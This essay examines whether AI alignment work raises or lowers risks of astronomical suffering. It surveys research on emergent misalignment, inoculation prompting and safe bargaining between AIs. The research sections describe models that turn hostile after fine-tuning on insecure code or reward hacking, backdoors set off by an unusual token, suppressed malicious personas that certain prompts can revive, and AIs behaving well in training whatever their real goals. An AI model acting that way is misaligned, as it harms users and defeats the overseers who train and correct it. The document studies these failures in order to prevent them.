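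Near misses are also most likely at an intermediate stage of alignment research. Tomasik gives an everyday example of a near miss on Reducing Suffering. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to release them, which has created a trade in which hunters trap animals for release and then trap them again. The harm exists only because people care about animals. So a near miss may not require a single all-powerful AI that takes a formula too literally.

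### A question on the EA Forum

*Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* (MichaelStJules, 2021) asked how people weigh the ways this work could raise and lower s-risks. AI safety work could increase s-risks overall because it makes extinction less likely, and human survival makes some s-risks more likely. If a single AI killed everyone and had no interest in consciousness, no use for suffering minds and no dealings with agents who cared about them, the future would contain no astronomical suffering.

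This argument works better for nuclear war and pandemics than for AI. Gloor points out that those catastrophes set technology back, perhaps permanently, whereas a superintelligent AI would advance it and would probably settle space for its own purposes. Preventing an AI takeover therefore mostly changes who settles the universe, rather than whether anyone does. The comparison then depends on how much suffering an indifferent AI would create, which is much harder to predict than whether it would expand.

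A forum user called steve2152 answered by comparing AI development to darts. The bullseye is an AI that tries to do what people want. The rest of the board contains AIs with goals that vaguely resemble human ones, and some of those would be terrible. A dart that misses the board is a paperclip maximiser, which creates neither suffering nor happiness. If developers would normally miss the board, improving their aim a little could do harm. But steve2152 thinks they will easily hit it even without a safety community, because everyone who builds an AI wants it to do what they intend and will try the obvious ways to achieve that, so better aim would bring the dart closer to the bullseye.

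He acknowledged that this depends on the type of AGI he expects. Other designs might end up with goals as arbitrary as wanting to see only white, even after a reasonable effort to prevent it. MichaelStJules also doubted that the danger would end once an AI's goals were roughly close to the intended ones. An AI with goals closer to human ones might take more interest in sentient beings, create more of them and face more conflict with other agents.

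Another user, ofer, thought that creating an AGI with arbitrary goals was very dangerous in itself, partly because the training process could involve any amount of suffering. They also argued that preventing AI catastrophes gives humanity a better chance of a long period of careful reflection, which is a version of the option-value argument. This is probably the best general argument that alignment helps, but survival alone doesn't guarantee reflection. DiGiovanni points out that if people settle space before they have reflected enough, the distances between civilisations could make it very hard to coordinate on preventing suffering.

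When the discussion turned to whether anyone can know that safety research helps, steve2152 imagined two teams with an hour to prepare for an unfamiliar board game. One studies the rules, and the other throws the rulebook away and watches television. Neither has any feedback yet, but he would bet on the team that studies. The analogy fits targeted s-risk research better than general alignment work, because avoiding extinction is a somewhat different problem from reducing s-risks.

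MichaelStJules said the appropriate attitude to value learning, which is research on getting AI to learn what humans value, is "complex cluelessness", meaning that there are substantial reasons on both sides and no principled way to weigh them. He and steve2152 eventually agreed that some safety publications help on some plausible views and harm on none, while others involve real trade-offs. But steve2152 put most technical work in the first group, whereas MichaelStJules suspected that trade-offs were much more common. As possible sources of bias, ofer disclosed having spent a lot of time on AI safety, and steve2152 disclosed a conflict of interest.

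### A worked example

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. In it, AI development can end in distant failure (an AI with goals unrelated to human values), a near miss or success. Alignment work makes success more likely but also slightly raises the chance of a near miss. The numbers below are invented, and the two versions of the model differ only in how often distant failure leads to an s-risk.

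| Outcome | Probability without the extra work | Probability with it | Chance of an s-risk, version 1 | Chance of an s-risk, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant failure | 50% | 40% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Near miss | 1% | 1.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Success | 49% | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| **Total s-risk without the work** | | | **0.149%** | **0.599%** |
| **Total s-risk with the work** | | | **0.174%** | **0.534%** |

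In version 1, distant failure and success are equally dangerous, so replacing one with the other doesn't change the total risk, and the additional near misses increase it. In version 2, distant failure is ten times as dangerous, so preventing some of it reduces the risk by more than the near misses add. The two effects balance when distant failure has about a 0.35% chance of leading to an s-risk.

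People disagree about this figure. It could be very low if nearly every failed AI is a solitary paperclip maximiser with no use for suffering minds. It is higher if indifferent AIs often create suffering workers, run simulations of evolution or fight each other. steve2152's view is also closer to version 2, because fewer failed AIs are harmless if their goals usually vaguely resemble human ones.

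Other assumptions matter too. MichaelStJules's concern about successful alignment implies that the 0.1% chance of an s-risk after success might be too low. In version 2, alignment work would increase s-risks if that chance were above about 0.8%. But if researchers had already passed the point where near misses are most likely, further work would make them rarer. If it cut their probability from 1% to 0.5% and raised the probability of success to 59.5%, the total chance of an s-risk in version 1 would fall from 0.149% to about 0.125%.

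The model also treats all s-risks as equally bad, but an AI that deliberately maximised suffering would be far worse than one that caused some by accident. In version 2, alignment work goes from reducing expected suffering to increasing it once near-miss s-risks are about 3.6 times as bad as the others. Most near misses would probably not be this severe, and Gloor thinks the vast majority would contain no more suffering than a typical future with unaligned AI. But a few exceptionally bad ones could still dominate the average severity.

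No experiment has measured any of these quantities, and there may be no direct way to measure them before advanced AI exists. Any claim that alignment work clearly reduces or increases s-risks relies on a judgement about at least two of them.

### Neither sufficient nor necessary

Alignment might reduce s-risks overall but still leave important work undone. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) examines this possibility for conflict between AIs. If aligning AIs with their overseers' intentions is sufficient to prevent unwanted conflict, anyone worried about conflict can simply work on alignment. If it isn't, separate technical research on conflict can help with aligned AIs. Such research can also help make misaligned AIs less prone to conflict, unless alignment is necessary to prevent it.

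The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* describes three ways that aligned AIs could end up in conflicts their overseers don't want. They might be locked into designs that can't overcome problems of private information and commitment, and so fight even though each serves its own side faithfully. They might unintentionally corrupt the preferences of the people they serve. Or a catastrophe might leave people unable to intervene when an AI acts on a misunderstanding of what they want.

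Alignment may not be necessary for reducing suffering risks, because developers may be able to influence how a misaligned AI behaves in a conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that broad changes to training could give an AI goals that are less spiteful or less risk-seeking. Developers would have to make these changes early. Once an AI understands its situation well enough to behave as training rewards regardless of its real goals, its good behaviour reveals little about those goals, and further training may do little to change them.

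DiGiovanni applies the same claim to s-risks from AI in general. Preventing them may require only rough control over an AI's preferences, which could be easier than making misalignment very unlikely. Gloor also argues that someone who expects alignment to fail can still reduce s-risks by trying to influence what kind of misaligned AI people build.

The argument that alignment isn't sufficient to prevent s-risks is stronger than the argument that it isn't necessary. Alignment can't prevent every s-risk, because an aligned AI could obey a sadist, and aligned AIs could serve rival governments. The argument against necessity is partly trivial, because a misaligned AI might happen to cause no suffering. The more useful version, that people can deliberately make misaligned AIs safer, still needs evidence from real systems.

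The two claims show that some targeted s-risk work would still be useful whether or not alignment succeeds. They don't settle whether alignment helps on balance. A seat belt is neither sufficient nor necessary for surviving a crash, but it still makes survival more likely.

### What a joint portfolio should contain

Gloor thinks people pay too much attention to whether alignment work raises or lowers s-risks. If effective altruist alignment researchers stopped working, AI companies would still try to make their systems do what the companies want, so near misses and obedient tools would remain a danger. He also expects alignment work to affect s-risks less than the best targeted measures would, because its influence is only indirect and its benefits and harms partly cancel out. He would rather ask what combination of projects makes alignment likely to succeed while also reducing s-risks overall.

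In version 1 of the worked example, alignment work raised the total from 0.149% to 0.174%. Targeted research could cancel that increase if it cut the chance that a near miss leads to an s-risk from 5% to about 3.4%. In version 2, the same research would reduce the total further, from 0.534% to about 0.509%. People who disagree about the effect of alignment work could therefore still agree to support a package that combines it with this research. On Reducing Suffering, Tomasik similarly concludes that people worried about near misses can probably do more by researching how to avoid them than by trying to change the total amount of alignment research.

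This is a good way to avoid a stalemate, but the sign of the net effect still matters. Not knowing whether the benefits or the harms are larger doesn't mean they cancel out. In version 1, the increase is about a sixth of the original risk. Designing a package to offset it requires at least a rough idea of how large it could be, which depends on some of the same unmeasured quantities. The sign also matters for deciding how to divide money between the two kinds of work.

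Gloor is moderately optimistic that alignment work reduces suffering risks on balance. He considers it roughly neutral or slightly positive from a suffering-focused perspective if researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they take care to avoid them. He expects many researchers to take at least some care anyway, because it makes sense to build in several layers of protection when a problem is complex and unfamiliar.

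### Which kinds of safety work help most?

"AI safety" includes work with very different effects on s-risks. The verdicts below are judgements based on the pathways, not on measured results.

| Kind of work | How it could lower s-risks | How it could raise them | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Developers could detect spite or distorted goals | A tyrant could check that an AI is loyal | Lowers them |
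| Value learning | An AI could learn to care about suffering | An AI could learn exactly what people most want to avoid | Unclear, and most worrying in early systems |
| Corrigibility | People could correct a near miss | Whoever controls the AI could redirect it | Lowers them if the controller is accountable |
| Governance | Rules could limit races, theft and unchecked power | Badly designed rules could concentrate power | Probably lowers them |
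| Slowing development | Researchers would have more time to find mistakes | Less careful developers could take the lead | Depends on who slows down |

Value learning is the most controversial area. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that designers should keep an AI far from any design that could lead to an outcome worse than everybody's quick death. A complete description of human values would also let an AI identify the worst possible world, which makes sign errors and extortion more dangerous. When MichaelStJules asked whether this made value learning risky, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it did but called the situation complicated.

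Yudkowsky considers giving the AI a decoy, such as an extreme aversion to paper with a particular meaningless string written on it, so that if its goals were reversed, it would fill the universe with harmless paper. He expects this to fail because the AI would realise that the paper is dangerous only because of its own aversion, and would leave the aversion out of any successor it built. He prefers to limit early AGIs to specific tasks and not try to teach them human values in full. If they learn from labelled examples, people could label both death and fates worse than death "bad", so that the AGIs never learn to tell the two apart.

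This advice is harder to follow with language models because they learn from human writing, which includes detailed descriptions of what people fear. Learning about torture doesn't necessarily give an AI goals that refer to it, but developers can no longer rely on the AI lacking this information as a safeguard. They have to make sure that its goals don't use the information in the wrong way, and interpretability could help with this.

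Corrigibility means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. Gloor favours it because it gives people more time to notice a flaw before it becomes permanent. He also suggests first building a limited AI that doesn't try to represent human values in full, but makes the world more stable and prevents arms races. Both ideas reduce the risk of near misses, but they do little to stop a cruel ruler and could help one, so they work best alongside limits on who can give the AI orders.

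Governance could provide those limits. DiGiovanni recommends better security against hackers and stronger checks and balances inside AI companies, to keep malevolent people from gaining unchecked control. Coordination between companies would help too, because racing encourages them to skip precautions that prevent rare disasters but don't improve ordinary performance. Coordination might also reduce conflict between their AIs, since systems trained separately may have incompatible standards for a fair bargain. Gloor considers AI policy and strategy particularly valuable for people who focus on suffering.

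However, there is some reason to be cautious about governance work. In a comment that MichaelStJules quotes, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, wrote that whenever he investigated an AI-related intervention, he found it almost as likely to do harm as good, so he ended up mostly supporting research and training new people. steve2152 thought this applied mainly to governance and that technical safety research had fewer downsides. The difference may be that a researcher can often remove a dangerous detail from a paper before publishing it, while a law or an agreement between companies is harder to change once other people depend on it.

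Slowing development would give both alignment and s-risk researchers more time, which is especially valuable if near misses come from haste. But if only the most careful developers slow down, somebody with worse values or weaker safeguards may build the first AGI. A slowdown that included all the leading developers would avoid this problem and reduce the pressure to race.

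## What does research aimed at suffering risks consist of?

Most targeted s-risk research now belongs to two programmes at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). In one, researchers run training experiments on language models to find out how the models acquire malicious characters and how to prevent it. In the other, they study safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way AIs bargain that leave every side at least as well off. The experiments on character use present-day models, so the results can contradict the researchers' expectations, as some did in 2026. The bargaining research is mostly mathematics and relies on assumptions about future AIs. Work on cooperative AI, fail-safe design and screening people for malevolence has produced less that anyone can test.

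### Emergent misalignment

A model persona is a stable cluster of character traits that a language model shows across situations. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) considers malicious personas an especially worrying alignment failure from an s-risk perspective. It also finds personas useful for reasoning about how training in one setting changes behaviour in another. *Summer Update 2025* (Taylor, 2025) names spite among the harmful traits CLR hopes to discover and counteract.

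The best-known result in this area is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues, including researchers at CLR, reported in 2025. They took finished language models and trained them further, or fine-tuned them, on examples of insecure code. Then they asked the models eight open-ended questions to see whether anything else had changed. The models had learned to write insecure code, but had also become more likely to promote anti-human views.

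Very similar training on secure code didn't produce the effect, so practice at coding wasn't the cause. The misalignment was milder when the training prompts gave an educational reason for wanting insecure code, so the intention the code implies seems to matter, not just its flaws.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Inoculation Prompting*. They sampled 100 answers to each of the eight questions and had another model grade every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They discarded answers that scored below 30 for coherence and counted any remaining answer that scored below 50 for alignment as misaligned. They trained three copies of the model in each setting to see how much the results varied by chance.

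The rate of misaligned answers depends on the model and the data. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested three small models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and found that 6.6–7.3% of their answers were misaligned.

Models can become misaligned even when their training data aren't dangerous. In a follow-up, CLR researchers and others trained models on examples of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while defeating its purpose. One example asks for a glossary of financial terms and promises a better grade for more terms. The answer pads the list with near-duplicates, such as "asset" and "financial asset". Models trained on such examples also became misaligned in unrelated conversations.

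Tan and colleagues went further and used harmless data. When they trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, some misalignment still emerged. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. They hypothesize that the model treats the odd answers as a sign of bad intent and moves away from its usual helpful character. If they are right, developers can't prevent malicious personas just by removing malicious examples from the training data.

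### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a way to train a model on flawed data without making the flaw part of its general character. Developers add a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the start of every training example, fine-tune the model as usual, and remove the instruction when they test or use the model.

Tan and colleagues first tried inoculation on a harmless problem. They rewrote the answers to a set of mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers used capitalized Spanish everywhere. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the resulting model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the researchers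 added the instruction only to the Spanish half, the model reliably used French.

The same method also reduced emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers from models trained on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour in their training data. In the study of 6.9-billion-parameter models, a strong inoculation prompt cut the rate of misaligned answers from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%.

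The wording of the instruction matters. Tan and colleagues compared an instruction that described code with subtle errors against a placebo of almost the same length and style that didn't mention errors, and only the first worked. They think this is because the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's character in general.

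They tested this idea by teaching a small model that an invented assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and another called Alice writes in capitals. They then trained it on Spanish text in capitals, with either "You are Bob" or "You are Alice" as the inoculation. Bob's name suppressed Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, but Alice's name had a weaker effect on capitals, so the explanation fits only part of the evidence.

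Inoculation can also protect against a backdoor, a hidden cue that triggers bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code, each marked with an unusual string of characters, with 6,000 unmarked examples of secure code. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers when given the string. An inoculation prompt that mentioned "an unusual token" largely prevented these answers, although it didn't identify the token or the bad examples. A prompt that mentioned only evil did little to prevent them.

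Researchers in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic independently developed the same technique, using models that learned to cheat on software tests. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, later work at Anthropic found that the technique prevents both reward hacking and the misalignment that follows from it. Research by a small s-risk organisation has therefore reached at least one leading developer.

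### A confounder

Two CLR researchers, Riché and Warncke (2026), found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that part of the apparent success of inoculation comes from what they call conditionalization. An inoculated model is always given a particular instruction in training and never in the test, so it may learn to behave in the new way only when that instruction is present. This would make any trait seem to disappear in the test, including traits that developers want to keep.

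An irrelevant instruction can reveal the problem, because it gives the model something to associate with the training data but says nothing about the unwanted trait. Riché and Warncke used sentences such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise". They repeated seven experiments from earlier papers on inoculation, with these results:

| Training data | Did irrelevant instructions suppress traits? | Did inoculation also suppress the wanted trait? |
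|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strongly | Strongly |
| Spanish in capitals | No, they strengthened them | Strongly |
| Bad medical advice | Moderately | Strongly |
| Insecure code | Moderately | Strongly |
| Reward hacking | Moderately | Strongly |
| Simple programming problems | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Arguments from an online debating forum | Moderately | Moderately |

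In the medical, coding and reward-hacking rows, the "wanted" trait is the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code. Nobody would want this behaviour in a real product, but measuring it shows whether inoculation removes only its target.

Riché and Warncke also replaced the single fixed instruction with thousands of rephrased versions, so that the model could not rely on exact wording. This usually brought back the wanted trait, but often much of the unwanted one too. With insecure code, rephrasing eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment.

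Some inoculation prompts may work because they leave the model almost nothing to learn. If an instruction to write insecure code already makes the model write the kind of code in the training data, training barely changes it, and the misalignment doesn't appear. In the insecure-code experiment, the only inoculation prompt that worked was of this kind. The more general prompt about malice, which had worked for Tan and colleagues, failed.

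Riché and Warncke think that inoculation, when it works well, mostly does what its inventors say. They don't conclude that the earlier findings were wrong, but they can't tell how much of the measured effect comes from conditionalization. Their own experiments are also limited, because they used weaker models than GPT-4.1 and trained only one copy for each data point. In the 6.9-billion-parameter models, inoculation reduced misalignment by more than placebo prompts did, which supports the more favourable view of inoculation.

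For s-risks, the most troubling possibility is that inoculation hides a malicious persona instead of preventing it. Tan and colleagues found that a short instruction about how the model writes code could still bring out misalignment in an inoculated model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that the prompts most likely to revive the suppressed behaviour put the model into an internal state similar to its state during training. These prompts didn't need to resemble the inoculation prompt in wording, so a developer who searched only for suspicious phrases could miss them.

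### From a nasty chatbot to an s-risk

Emergent misalignment is good evidence for one step in the argument about spiteful AI, that developers can produce a malicious character without choosing to. In these experiments, researchers rewarded padded glossaries or strange musical tastes, and the models also showed some hostility. This weakens one of Davidson's reasons for doubting that AIs will be sadistic, which is that developers choose what to reward.

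The rest of the argument requires much more than this result. A model that praises tyrants in one answer out of 14 doesn't necessarily have a goal that it would pursue over months or protect from correction, and it doesn't control the resources that an s-risk requires. The eight questions measure what a model says, and a model could give an alarming answer but still behave well when making decisions.

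They also measure misalignment in general, which isn't the same as wanting others to suffer. A more direct test would give a model the chance to accept a loss to hurt somebody, and see whether it still did so in unfamiliar situations. CLR has investigated whether models become spiteful after training on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss. It had not published the results by the end of 2025.

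This is also somewhat reassuring, because if personas come from training data and short instructions, developers can study them cheaply and perhaps correct them before AIs become powerful. It is unclear how far this carries over to other kinds of training, because Tan and colleagues studied only training on example answers, while developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

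In mid-2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) decided to concentrate on malevolent personas. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes its earlier experiments as mostly about how to make a model learn some character traits from its training and not others. That is useful to everyone who trains models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have done follow-up work on emergent misalignment. Malevolence is closer to what distinguishes s-risk research from the rest of AI safety, so the narrower focus probably makes CLR less likely to duplicate work that larger groups would do anyway. CLR had not yet published the new agenda when it announced the change.

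### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. To know whether an agreement is a Pareto improvement, people usually need to predict how things would go without it. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of a choice between having Alice and Bob play Chicken and giving them $5 each. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Whether the $5 is better for both depends on how they would have played. If each expects the other to swerve, neither will want the money.

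A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) avoids the need for a forecast. Let *p* stand for the bargaining plans that all the agents would otherwise follow, and let *u*ᵢ(*p*) be what agent *i* gets when they follow them. An SPI is a rule *f* that changes the plans so that

*u*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*p*) for every agent *i* and every *p* in some set *P*.

The word "every" makes it safe, because the agents don't have to agree on which plans they would have followed or on what would count as a fair deal.

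*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how this works in a version of Chicken. The two players first bind themselves to act in a certain way for each combination of "dare" and "swerve". Each then writes one of the two words on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices at the same time. The numbers in each cell are the payoffs to players 1 and 2.

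| Choices | Ordinary game | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra value comes from a move called Concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing if player 1 dares. Player 2 would never choose it without an agreement. Under the agreement, if player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 hands over 3, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each.

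The agreement changes every payoff *v* to 0.5*v* + 2.5. Nobody does worse in any row, and the differences between payoffs are all halved. In the ordinary game, a player who dares gains 2 if the other swerves and loses 10 if the other dares. With the agreement, these become 1 and 5. In both games, daring is the better choice only if the probability that the other player dares is less than one-sixth. Players who care only about expected payoffs therefore have no more reason to dare than before.

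*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) makes explicit the assumption that the players will play both games the same way. That is reasonable for ideal players, but real ones might react to the new setting itself.

SPIs of this kind aren't rare. Sauerberg and Oesterheld searched for them in 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine moves per player. They found that letting players pay each other made SPIs much more common and more valuable. Payments also gave the players more to divide, which made it harder for them to agree on which SPI to use.

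They also describe another version of Chicken, in which the players sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 if they both dare. A buyer who expects each player to dare one-sixth of the time should pay up to 24 × 1/36, or two-thirds, which the players share. The contract works like insurance in reverse, since the players receive a fixed sum now and pay out if they both dare.

### A worked example with two AIs

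For conflict between AIs, the Center on Long-Term Risk emphasises two kinds of SPI. One is the surrogate goal, which gives threateners a harmless target. The other is simulated conflict, in which AIs that fail to agree honour the result of a simulated war and don't fight a real one. (The simulation would have to contain no minds that could suffer.)

Suppose two AIs make incompatible demands 20% of the time, and the resulting conflict has a payoff of −50 for each. If they keep the same demands but replace the conflict with a harmless outcome worth 0, each gains 0.2 × 50 = 10 on average.

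The gain is certain only if the demands really do stay the same. Unlike the agreement in Chicken, this one reduces the penalty for asking too much without reducing the reward. An AI might respond by asking for more, much as a driver with good insurance might take less care. Suppose a successful deal is worth 20 to each AI:

| Situation | Incompatible demands | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
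| No agreement | 20% | 6 |
| Agreement, same demands | 20% | 16 |
| Agreement, higher demands | 60% | 8 |
| Agreement, much higher demands | 80% | 4 |
| Higher demands, but one AI refuses the agreement | 40% | −8 |

The benefit to the AIs disappears once their demands clash 70% of the time. Someone who cares mainly about suffering would worry most about the last row, where an AI has become bolder because it expected protection, and real conflict is twice as common as with no agreement. In the two rows above it, the AIs miss out on good deals but no real conflict takes place.

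CLR has proposed two conditions to rule this out. Participation independence means that an AI makes the same demands whether or not the other side joins the SPI. Foreknowledge independence also requires these to be the demands it would have made if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't join. An AI that always demands 60% meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of an SPI, as in the last row of the table. CLR hasn't settled which of the conditions an SPI needs.

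Surrogate goals similarly require the AI to be as likely to give in to a threat against its surrogate goal as to an equally credible threat against what it really values. If it gives in less often, threateners will target what it really values instead, and if it gives in more often, it invites more threats.

### Why capable AIs might not use them

CLR thinks AIs clever enough to cause a catastrophe will probably adopt SPIs without help, since SPIs would benefit everyone. But it thinks the chance that they won't is large enough to matter, given the stakes.

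Everyone gains if all the agents adopt the same safe Pareto improvement (SPI), but each must decide alone whether to adopt it. An agent might fear that its willingness to take part will encourage the others to bargain harder, whether they join or not. Agents might also prefer different SPIs and fail to agree on one, which brings back the problem SPIs were supposed to solve.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents who submit programs that can respond to one another. It proposes "renegotiation", in which programs make their usual demands and look for something better only if those demands clash. CLR illustrates this with two AIs settling the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation, they make the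 same demands, but when these clash they fall back on a struggle for control without doomsday devices, which is still bad but better for both.

Under certain demanding conditions, each agent will choose renegotiation out of self-interest, and none will end up worse off than if it had given in completely. The proof assumes that agents make their commitments independently of one another. CLR suspects that it can drop this assumption but hasn't fully checked. Agents must also believe that others won't punish them for taking part, and must be able to verify how a rival's program would have behaved in circumstances that never arose. The last condition seems the hardest to meet with anything like a present-day language model, because even its developers can't reliably predict how it will behave in untried situations.

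People or early AIs could also rule out SPIs by accident. CLR imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. CLR suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. That may be optimistic, because the AI would have to judge for itself when the exception applied, and a rule against changing its own values is most useful when its judgement has gone wrong.

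### The 2026 agenda and its first tests

CLR published a research agenda on SPIs in April 2026, after a February workshop with outside researchers. The theoretical part concerns when agents would want SPIs and what might rule them out. CLR hopes to turn the answers into cheap precautions to recommend to AI companies. It is also building a benchmark to find out which parts of the research it could hand over to AI assistants. So far, its researchers have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when given plenty of background material.

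The other part of the agenda is evaluations of how current models behave. CLR wants to know whether a model recommends irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, and whether it fails to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help. It also plans to test whether models misunderstand what an SPI is, reason badly about other parties' incentives, or express confidence on questions experts still dispute.

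By summer 2026, CLR had published a short report on its first evaluations, which tested whether models were willing to make commitments that would unwisely rule out SPIs. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how he plans to continue this work and what he would count as an unambiguous mistake. At this stage, CLR is looking for clear examples of such mistakes, first in simple conversations and then in realistic negotiations. Such an example can show that a model is capable of a mistake, but not how often it would make one. CLR expects that clear failures may occur in only a small fraction of high-stakes situations, and isn't sure how much can be learned about future models from present ones.

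The evaluations can show that a model gives bad advice about commitments and that a page of explanation improves the advice. They don't test what matters most, which is whether powerful AIs would otherwise fight and whether an SPI would stop them. CLR recognises that interventions could do harm, for example by making an AI put off commitments that would have supported an SPI. It also says that a shortage of researchers is holding this work back.

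### Cooperative AI

The strongest results in cooperative AI concern what agents can achieve when they can read and verify each other's commitments. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Suppose each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual betrayal, and 5 for betraying a cooperator. Now suppose the players submit programs that can read each other's code, and one submits a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. The other player's best choice is to submit the same program and get 3 points, because any other program would get at most 1.

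Game theorists have generalised this by proving that, with suitable commitments, players can sustain any possible outcome that gives each of them at least what they could guarantee alone. But as Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out, that leaves a huge number of outcomes and no way to choose between them. Two AIs could both accept this theorem and still go to war over which outcome to pick. SPI research is largely an attempt to make progress without solving the problem of how to choose an outcome.

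### Fail-safe design

Fail-safe design is meant to ensure that if an AI's goals go wrong, the result is useless rather than full of suffering. DiGiovanni counts research on reducing near misses among the most robust targeted approaches. The work so far consists mainly of design principles, such as Yudkowsky's advice to keep early AIs away from complete descriptions of human values.

The surrogate goal is the most fully developed fail-safe. An AI that faces threats has a reason to keep a surrogate goal, unlike Yudkowsky's paper decoy. But a surrogate goal protects only against extortion, so it would not help with an AI that has a slightly wrong idea of happiness.

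Research on suffering risks could build on emergent misalignment experiments, in which training aimed at one result produces a related but worse one. Researchers could train a model on a deliberately distorted account of human welfare and measure whether ordinary safety checks catch the distortion. If the checks missed it, that would support the concern about near misses more directly than arguments about sign errors do.

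### Screening for malevolence

Measures against malevolence aim to keep cruel people away from powerful AI. The obvious method is to screen candidates for important positions, but ambitious people have a strong incentive to lie on a personality test. Even if everyone answered honestly, a test would wrongly flag many people, because extreme malevolence is uncommon. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of candidates are dangerously malevolent, and a test identifies 80% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 candidates, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 495, so only 14% of those flagged would be dangerous.

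The most relevant data come from the survey on eternal punishment, in which differences in sadism account for only about 6% of the variation in support for creating hell. This suggests that sadism is worth measuring, but that a sadism score would be a poor way to identify people who want others to suffer forever. Measures of fanaticism account for somewhat more of the variation, up to 14%.

A screening result is therefore more useful as a reason to look closely at someone than as grounds for excluding them. Rules that stop any single person from giving an AI unchecked orders don't depend on detecting malevolence, so they would also restrain a leader who passed every test and became cruel later.

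## Should more research explore a wider range of scenarios?

More research should probably explore a wider range of scenarios, but on a modest scale and in stages. This exploratory research looks for s-risks and remedies that current agendas leave out, and aims to estimate how likely and how preventable those risks are. It is part of macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale developments matter most for the long-term future and what to do about them. A small search could improve how people spend a much larger sum, but nobody may be able to tell good discoveries from bad ones.

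### A short list from a small group

A handful of writers, many of whom have worked at CLR or CRS, described the main pathways to an s-risk. Baumann allowed for gaps in his typology by separating known s-risks from unknown ones. He also distinguished s-risks that somebody causes from those that somebody fails to prevent, and sorted them by the kind of being that suffers.

These distinctions can help identify gaps in the research. Three types of risk (agential, incidental and natural), two kinds of responsibility (action and omission) and three kinds of victim (humans, animals and digital minds) make 18 combinations. Research on malicious AI characters and on bargaining between AIs mostly deals with agents who cause suffering on purpose, which covers three of the 18. Researchers should check the other 15, although several may turn out to be empty or unimportant.

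Publications from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) are similarly concentrated. By early December, CLR's *Research* page listed 15 outputs from 2026, nine on model personas and six on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). This count excludes unpublished research. Specialising makes sense for an organisation with fewer than 20 employees, but CLR does most of the targeted work in the field, so the topics it leaves out may get no attention.

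Researchers may also choose subjects they enjoy. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, suggests that people may be more likely to think of a hypothesis if they find it interesting. Running software that happens to suffer, for a dull commercial reason, could matter just as much as conflict between superintelligent AIs, but it doesn't raise the same interesting questions in game theory.

A neglected scenario might be easier to prevent, even if it is less likely. Suppose scenario A has a 1% chance of happening, and $1 million of work would remove a thousandth of that risk. Scenario B has a 0.1% chance, but the same money would remove a twentieth of it. Work on A lowers the total risk by 0.001 percentage points and work on B by 0.005, so B is the better choice if the two are equally bad. amarcusdavis, in *The single-factor trap in philanthropy*, warns that funders who reject a whole area as intractable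 often reject achievable work within it.

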